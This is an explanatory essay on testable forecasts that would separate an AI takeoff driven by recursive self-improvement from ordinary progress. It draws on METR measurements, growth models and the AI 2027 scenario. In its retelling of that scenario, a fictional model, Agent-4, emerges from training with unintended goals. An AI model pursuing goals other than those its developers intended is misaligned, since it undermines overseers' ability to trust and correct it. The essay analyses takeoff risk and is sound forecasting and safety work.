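# Testable forecasts that separate an AI takeoff from ordinary software progress

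## The two views and the terms they use

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI does more and more of the research. It depends on what researchers call recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. For example, a model might take an hour to write experiment code that would have taken a researcher a day. The researcher could then test more ideas that month and use one that works to train the next model, which would write experiment code even faster.

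In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and people who follow the field interpret this in two ways. Those who hold the takeoff view think that a takeoff is beginning or close. Those who hold the ordinary-progress view think that AI, however useful, improves and spreads like other major technologies, and that human and outside bottlenecks will continue to limit the pace. Both groups think AI is important, but they disagree about how far it can speed up its own development before it is held back by something it cannot speed up.

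The code is written by AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or other programs. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question, an agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account by the company that makes the Claude models, describes engineers who direct and review this work and no longer type the code themselves. In one recurring test, the company gives each new model some training code and asks for a faster version. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times in April 2026. The task suits an agent well because timing the code immediately shows whether a change has helped, whereas much of research has no such quick test.

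### Measuring models and the research behind them

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and timed people with the relevant expertise to find out how long each task takes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The model itself may need far less time than that to do such a task, and the figure does not mean that it could stand in for an employee for an afternoon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities relevant to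 AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. A capability index avoids this problem by fitting one score from many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models over time. The research group Epoch AI has one, the ECI, and Anthropic computes an internal version, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on the AECI for much of its public argument. By METR's figures, Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year up to October 2025 and 29 points a year after that.

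An acceleration factor is the present rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. Here it is 29 divided by 15, or about 1.9. The decimal is not reliable, because METR gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this calculation alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies.

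Two more terms are used to measure better methods and increased computing power in the same unit. A method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If a new training method reaches last year's score with a third of the computing power, its multiplier is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the accumulated compute multipliers. If a company finds one method with a multiplier of 3 and another with a multiplier of 2, then trains with ten times as much computing power, its effective compute becomes 60 times as large.

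Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. An uplift of 4 means that researchers get as much done in one hour with AI as in four hours without it. Labour uplift is easily confused with the speed of research, but the two can differ widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else has sped up, standard economic assumptions imply a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not increase, so Kwa estimates that research and development is about 1.8 times as fast.

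The figures 8, 2.8 and 1.8 all describe the same quarter at the same company. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa's 2.8 would shrink if AI writes wordier code than people do, or writes a good deal of code that hardly anyone needs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* converts uplift into AI progress at a lower rate, with an uplift of 4 making progress 1.75 times as fast. Part of the gap is probably due to what each estimate includes, since some AI progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't by themselves make those runs larger.

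### Exponential growth and takeoff

AI capability has grown exponentially on several of these measures for years. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. In a takeoff, the growth rate itself would rise as capability increased, as if the interest rate climbed with the balance. People often mistake exponential growth alone for a takeoff.

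Exponential growth can also happen without help from AI. Kwa estimates that computing power roughly triples every year. If companies did nothing but buy chips at that pace, effective compute would also triple every year, and charts of it would show a steep rise.

The trouble is that a steady exponential, an accelerating series and one that is about to level off can start out almost the same. Suppose that somebody measures a capability at regular intervals, beginning at 100:

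| Reading | Steady | Accelerating | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 420 | 380 |
| 3 | 800 | 924 | 684 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2,310 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 6,930 | 1,283 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 27,720 | 1,411 |

The steady series doubles at every reading. In the accelerating series the growth factor rises from 2 to 2.1, 2.2, 2.5, 3 and finally 4, and in the flattening series it falls from 2 to 1.9, 1.8, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.1. The accelerating and flattening series each differ from the steady one by only 5 per cent at the second reading and about 15 per cent at the third, a difference that the error in a typical AI measurement could easily hide. Three readings later the accelerating series is almost twenty times the flattening one. Telling the series apart early requires looking at the growth factors, which are much harder to measure than the levels.

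A single rise in the growth rate is also consistent with both a takeoff and a one-time shift to a faster, steady pace. METR's figures for Anthropic show gains of 15 points a year, then 29. If the yearly gains from here on run 29, 29, 29, Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace. If each gain exceeds the last by the same ratio, they run 29, 56, 108, and that is a takeoff. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI the plausible cause. The essay also claims that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within a year, but that claim depends on the acceleration compounding, which the threshold does not require.

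The rise also has to come from AI, because a growth rate can go up for other reasons. For example, an industry might have two firms, one with sales of 90 that double every year and one with sales of 10 that grow fivefold every year. Total sales go from 100 to 230 to 610 to 1,970, so the industry's yearly growth factor rises from 2.3 to 2.7 to 3.2. It rises because the faster-growing firm becomes a larger part of the total, even though each firm keeps growing at the same rate.

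More spending can also speed up progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of that acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments as well, which is separate from the computing power used to train the final model. After counting this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Both sides accept that progress at Anthropic has sped up. But a feedback loop that needs more chips in every round can go only as fast as chip production and budgets allow, so it is much slower than one that needs no new chips.

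### The takeoff view in its own words

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the takeoff view. It is a month-by-month scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In mid-2025 its agents are clumsy and unreliable. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets the company make algorithmic progress, meaning progress in methods rather than hardware, 50 per cent faster than it would without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. It is nearly as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but only about as good as a lower-ranking OpenBrain scientist at research taste, the judgement of what to study next.

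In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, in March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, yet algorithmic progress rises to only four times its normal pace, because experiments still take computing power and extra coders bring diminishing returns. *AI 2027* attributes about half of historical progress to algorithms and the other half to hardware, so it equates four times the algorithmic pace with roughly twice the overall pace. (Strictly, half at four times and half at the old speed makes 2.5.) When the scenario is compared with real data, a measured doubling of overall progress therefore corresponds to Agent-3 in March 2027. This fits the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D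 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's result is several months ahead of the scenario.

An advocate of ordinary progress could accept much of the story up to this point. The argument for a takeoff rests on what happens next. With coding automated, OpenBrain turns its coders to producing training exercises for the skills in which Agent-3 is still weak, including research taste, so that training can remove the human bottleneck. The multiplier reaches 25 by August, and Agent-4 raises it to about 50 in September. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and AI 2027 calls such a system a "superhuman AI researcher". A practical test is whether a company would rather keep the AI alone than keep the world's best human researchers without AI. Computing power for experiments is still a severe limit, but the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress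 every week. Agent-4 has also come out of training with goals other than the intended ones. The story then branches into a race ending and a more hopeful one.

The step from 4 to 50 takes six months and is the least certain part of the scenario. *AI 2027* says that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might take the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A slower takeoff would therefore count against the scenario's dates without refuting the view.

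### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month, April 2025. The word "normal" has misled many readers. The essay compares AI to electricity, expects it to have profound effects, and argues that people should treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. Some months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core of their view, which is that a long causal chain connects a gain in capability to a change in society. They argue that building AI only starts this chain, and that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it.

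The chain has four stages, and Narayanan gives an example of each in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. First, somebody invents a method, such as the large language model. Then somebody turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn what the product is good for and start building simple apps of their own. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

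Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that recursive self-improvement cannot remove many of the limits on what AI can do. Those limits lie outside the AI, in institutions or in knowledge that comes only from use in the world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the contrast with *AI 2027*, where superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory. In Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, progress comes from rough feedback between research and real use.

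Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they were puzzled when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 won them converts. Their position is consistent, but it also means that no benchmark result can count for much against them. Their claim that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement is easier to disprove. METR's assessment, published a year after they wrote it, bears directly on that claim, though one doubling at one company hardly overturns it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two camps' joint statement in Asterisk, quotes their concession that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

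The joint statement also narrows the dispute by defining strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, at virtually everything, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, because automating one part of the research process makes something else the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether present systems lead there. *AI 2027* treats current developments as harbingers of strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that no laboratory can produce it without a long feedback loop with the real world.

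### Between the camps

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position can be coherent, since each view comes with its own account of how technology changes society. Some people still hold one, including Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records both positions in his November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Erdil expects great change and eventually full automation, but he doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, better AIs use them ever more efficiently, and this loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. He thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in this and puts its probability well below 50%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

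Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether ingenuity can overcome shortages of chips and data. Current models need enormous amounts of data to learn things that people learn from a few examples. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear once AI systems do AI research on their own. If the weaknesses persist, AI will still transform the economy, but only as fast as the supply of chips and data allows. Erdil's views are not moderate by ordinary standards, and he agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a serious plan.

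### Capability, research speed and effect

What AI agents can do, how fast AI research goes, and how the outside world changes are separate questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next. In the joint statement, both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. *AI 2027* treats some of those benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same scores are a poor measure of real work, so a model could solve software test problems at a superhuman level and still be unable to take over a software engineer's job.

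AI research can also speed up before the wider world changes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may come gradually, at least at first, but rejects the label "normal" because a technology can arrive gradually without being continuous with past ones. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and sells nothing based on them until July 2027, after its research has run at several times normal speed for half a year. A believer in an early takeoff would therefore expect to see little change in economic statistics. Conversely, a boom in AI products could come entirely from firms learning to use existing models.

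This makes the two views hard to test against each other. Before the joint statement, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term points on which they strongly disagreed, and to their surprise found none. They wanted a discriminating forecast, which is a dated, checkable prediction whose probability differs clearly between the two views. The likelihood ratio measures how well an outcome separates the views. It is the probability of the outcome under one view divided by its probability under the other. If an event has a probability of 60 per cent under the takeoff view and 20 per cent under the ordinary-progress view, the ratio is 3, and seeing the event should triple the odds of a takeoff. If the probabilities are 60 and 50 per cent, the ratio is 1.2, and seeing the event should barely change the odds.

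Probabilities are easier to get from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027* and attach numbers and months to nearly everything they forecast. When they asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, the two answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios for later years make sense only within the other worldview. In *On different worldviews*, a sympathetic reader compares their position to a null hypothesis, the default that stands until somebody produces evidence against it. Evidence can still refute such a position, but usually someone other than its holders has to work out what it predicts.

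## Theory of how AI help speeds up AI research

Better AI adds to the labour available for AI research, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Whether a speed-up compounds depends on which effect is stronger. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model in which more researchers find more ideas, but new ideas become harder to find. Several recent models of AI takeoff start from it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use Jones's model to work out what AI companies would have to measure to know whether a takeoff has begun.

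### The growth model

A common version for AI is:

growth rate of A ∝ (Lᵃ × E¹⁻ᵃ)ᵏ × A⁻ᵇ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A is software efficiency, the product of all the compute multipliers that researchers have found. L is research labour by people or AI. E is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas.

The exponent a is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. With a = 0.5, four times the labour on the same chips gives twice the research effort. The exponent k measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and lower if researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With b = 0.5 and constant effort, progress is ten times slower once A has risen a hundredfold.

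If AI does all the research labour, a company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. If E stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power ak − b. Growth therefore speeds up only if ak is greater than b.

For example, let ak be 0.5. If b is 0.4, a tenfold gain in A raises the growth rate about 1.26 times. If b is 0.7, the same gain cuts the growth rate to about 0.63 of what it was. Suppose the first tenfold gain takes a year in both cases. The later ones then take:

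| Tenfold gain in A | With b = 0.4 | With b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 30 months |
| Fourth | 6 months | 48 months |

AI does all the research in both columns, so full automation is not enough for a takeoff. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if returns diminish or some other input runs short. They instead describe a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

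Progress can accelerate in calendar time even when new ideas take more effort to find, if other gains outweigh that extra effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people work in parallel and avoid redoing what others had done. Both views predict that effort per discovery will rise, so observing a rise doesn't help decide between them.

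### Published estimates

Researchers can estimate the ratio of k to b from historical data, even though they can't observe either one directly. Software progress was fairly steady for years while AI companies kept increasing their research effort. In the model, growth holds steady only when the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so k divided by b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1.

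They call this calibration very rough. The tripling of A comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Other estimates that they list run from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10 times a year for all software improvements together. On the input side, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If software efficiency really grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the ratio is about 2.1. (The calculation uses logarithms, which is why it doesn't come out at 3.3.)

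There is little evidence on labour's weight, a. A company that spends well spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, so labour's share of research spending is a guide to a. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. Many calculations use an assumed value of one half.

The assumption that L grows in step with A also needs support, because A measures the cost of training a model and L depends on the cost of running one. *Appendix* on algorithmic improvement and labour production, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, gives an example in which AI labour rises exactly one for one with algorithmic improvement. Greenblatt calls the exact match a coincidence but thinks the true relationship is close to one for one, and slightly better if a company also works on making its AI faster.

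In the model with k = 1 and a = 0.5, a ratio of 1 makes b equal to 1, which is more pessimistic than either column of the table, and a tenfold gain in A cuts the growth rate to about 0.32 times its starting value. A ratio of 2.1 makes b about 0.48, and the same gain leaves the growth rate almost unchanged, at 1.05 times its starting value. The published estimates therefore differ on whether progress fades if experiment compute stays fixed, though most of them imply that it does.

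### Cotra's calculation

METR measured a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. In November 2026, Cotra worked backward from that doubling to ask how much AI must be helping the company's researchers.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and compute multipliers, which represent software's contribution, so their growth rates add. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one requires compute multipliers to grow three times as fast. If software contributed twice as much as training compute at the start, compute multipliers would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

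This step holds up fairly well. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The required factor is about 3.4 with a tripling of software efficiency, which is a little above Cotra's range, and about 2.7 with a tenfold rise. If AI caused only half of the speed-up, slightly more than Tadepalli allows, the factor falls to about 2.

Cotra next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. This step is much more sensitive to its assumptions than the previous one. If labour's weight is a third, as the salary figures suggest, the pace rises with the cube root of labour, and the same speedup takes 8 to 27 times the labour. If the weight is two thirds, about 3 to 5 times is enough.

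Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human staff grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra concludes that the uplift may now be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. The growth model can be used to check this estimate. If research effort had to triple every year to keep the old pace, it must grow ninefold a year to keep double that pace. Hiring and chip purchases still triple it, so AI has to supply the other factor of 3. If labour has half the weight, that takes nine times as much labour. An uplift of 4 would therefore have to rise to 10 after five months and 36 after a year.

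Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore consistent with AI having doubled the pace of software progress for about five months, but it fits poorly with a larger speed-up or a longer period. Starting from an uplift of 9, the same five months would require an uplift of about 56, which nobody reports. Either AI has been driving the speed-up for only a short time, or it accounts for less of the doubling than Cotra supposes.

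Estimates of the actual uplift vary widely. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding alone as 2, based partly on Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, which would bring coding uplift to about 2.4 by the end of October. That is far below 10, even though Kokotajlo is a leading advocate of the takeoff view. Lifland and colleagues also think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

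Even if the staff are right about an uplift of 12, the figures suggest that Anthropic has sped up and is roughly keeping its new speed, not that the acceleration is compounding. The average in Anthropic's April employee survey was 4, so the reported uplift tripled in about seven months. By the arithmetic above, it would have to rise about 3.6-fold in that time just to hold a doubled pace.

Cotra's conclusion depends on labour uplift and on labour's weight in research, and a company could measure both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and seeing how much each team achieves. Since that is expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

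### The strength of the feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much too weak for a takeoff. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

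Naam's chart of the loop links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, which Cunningham and colleagues belong to. In their version of the condition, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the ratio of k to b, which they set at 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort that a company gets from one more point on Epoch's capability index. The third is the number of index points that come from better software, which they put at about 6.5 each time A grows 2.7-fold.

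Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so one extra index point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate how far off that is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Over that period, AI's measured help to engineers rose from about nothing to the fourfold uplift that staff reported in April 2026, or 9 per cent per point, compounded. By this estimate, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

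The difference could easily come from the inputs. The fourfold uplift is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. It also applies to researchers' labour, which is only part of research effort. Here is the same formula with other published figures:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Labour uplift over 16 points | Weight of labour in research effort | Strength of the loop |
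|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 1 | 1.18 |

With Greenblatt's uplift of 1.7, the loop would have to be 4.6 to 9.3 times stronger to sustain itself, which is very close to Naam's range of 5 to 10. With the highest estimate of software progress and the staff's own estimate of uplift, the loop already sustains itself. Most combinations of estimates support Naam's view that the loop is currently too weak, but the size of Naam's shortfall depends on using the low estimate of uplift.

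All of these figures are also averages over more than a year, and the current value is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues think that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in the model, and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress has not sped up to match, the ratio of k to b is below 1 and the loop is weaker than the table suggests.

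Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding in November counts against that, but it leaves the estimate of the loop's strength largely unchanged, because a large rise in AI help can double the pace of research even if the loop's strength is well below 1. Research then slows as ideas get harder to find, unless AI help keeps rising for some other reason, such as larger training runs. Naam's conclusion depends on how much more research a company gets done for each point its models gain, and it would no longer hold if that figure rose above 15 per cent and stayed there.

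### Compute and data as bottlenecks

Ege Erdil doubts that plentiful labour can make up for a scarcity of everything else. In the debate that Patel recorded, Erdil put the probability of a software-only singularity over the following three years at 10 to 20 per cent. He meant a feedback loop that could produce about ten years of progress in six months without more chips or real-world data.

The growth model above assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute, which favours such a loop but may be false. Suppose instead that labour (L) and experiment compute (E) are each of little use without the other, and that research effort is 2LE/(L + E). Starting from L = E = 1 and holding compute fixed, ten times the labour raises effort from 1 to 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Cotra's calculation then has no solution, because no labour uplift could make compute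 multipliers grow 2.5 times as fast.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, published by the research group Forethought, reports interviews with AI researchers about how much faster progress would go with abundant AI labour. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. These are opinions, since none of the researchers had worked with such abundant labour, but they do know where research is held up now.

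However, the formula with a ceiling implies that extra researchers would have added almost nothing when companies had a hundredth of today's experiment compute, which seems implausible. Its defenders can answer that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so a small company could run more experiments on its chips when models were small. Cunningham and colleagues list this as an open question and report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

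Training compute may be a bottleneck too. Some researchers have found that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability is T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until the company also buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found improvements of this kind because growing compute gave them good reason to look for them. If chips became scarce, they might look for other kinds.

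The strongest worry about data is that most of what gets counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. AI can help filter text and build training exercises, but filtering is probably a one-time gain. AI may also speed up only the parts of the work that can be tested quickly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training becomes about twice as efficient, but it can't improve much further unless the other process improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and progress measured during one would look like a takeoff.

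In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to AI development without starting a runaway loop, because friction between the parts of the process means that more agents and compute bring more loss and repetition. This corresponds to a low k in the growth model. Lambert gives reasons but no measurement, so his argument has less weight than the evidence on compute.

We can't tell from the theory whether Kokotajlo is right that automated research would soon remove the need for so much data, because that depends on whether better ways of learning exist and whether AI can find them with the available chips. To test Erdil's view, researchers would need to measure the growth of compute multipliers at a company whose experiment compute and supply of outside data have stopped growing. So far AI companies have kept buying more of both, so their overall progress is little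 evidence for or against a software-only loop.

If chips and data can grow, a takeoff could also happen through economic loops. More capable AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model with these loops, whose strengths add to that of the software loop. A software loop of 0.6 would become self-sustaining if the economic loops contributed more than 0.4. The economic loops are slower because chips have to be built, and at present they depend mostly on investors, who fund much more of the companies' spending than revenue does.

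### Davidson's modelling and the time each round takes

Tom Davidson of Forethought has done much of the formal work on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. In Davidson's models, AI can do research as well as people can, and total AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency. For progress to speed up, the gain from extra labour must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

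Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate how much progress such a loop would bring before it ran out. They give about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years.

Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent and Davidson and Houlden's 20 per cent are closer than one might expect from the two camps' reputations, though Erdil's figure covers only the next three years and Davidson and Houlden's is conditional on AI having already automated the research. The other reason for the high 60 per cent is that three years' progress in one is a modest threshold, which a loop can pass without sustaining itself. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100 overnight. With ak at 0.5, software progress becomes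 ten times as fast. With b at 0.7, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, so the pace starts to fall at once. If software efficiency had been tripling every year, the company would still get about five years' worth of software progress in the first twelve months, provided it could use each improvement immediately.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper does far too little to stress how crude its estimates are. The criticism is fair. The model's equations are simple, but its results depend on judgements about returns and limits in a situation nobody has seen. The quantities to watch for Davidson's side are the size of the initial jump in labour and the ratio of k to b once AI does most of the work. All current estimates of that ratio come from a time when people did most of the work.

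Jones's model treats improvement as continuous, so each gain speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice a company often has to train a new model first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time" and argues that most models neglect it. If a round takes three months, there are only four rounds in a year, however much each one adds. Growth can approach infinity by a finite date, as some of the continuous models predict, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely and expects growth to speed up as AI shortens each round, then settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter.

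Ord also shows that a single measurement of loop strength can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because the strength can change as AI improves. A strength above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and a strength below 1 is some evidence against it. This weakens Naam's argument and Cotra's extrapolation about equally. It isn't reassuring, because research that ran ten times as fast, without any compounding, would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

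Lifland and colleagues now include training time in their forecasting model, and found that doing so makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Generation time is also easier to measure than labour uplift, because a company knows when it started and finished each training run. Ord suggests governments might require the leading companies to report it, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

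## Trends in benchmark scores

Only the AI companies know how long their training runs take and how much more research each new model helps them do. Everyone else has to rely mainly on test scores, and most people look for signs of a takeoff in METR's chart of time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart usually mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

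### How METR computes a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A program scores each attempt.

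A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people have about five years of relevant experience on average but come to each task with little context, so they resemble new hires or freelancers more than established staff. On problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

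Each AI agent tries every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the success rate is one half. METR fits h and β to the agent's record of successes and failures.

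The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. In the first study, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would succeed on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

A 50 per cent success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

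### From seven months to 3.6
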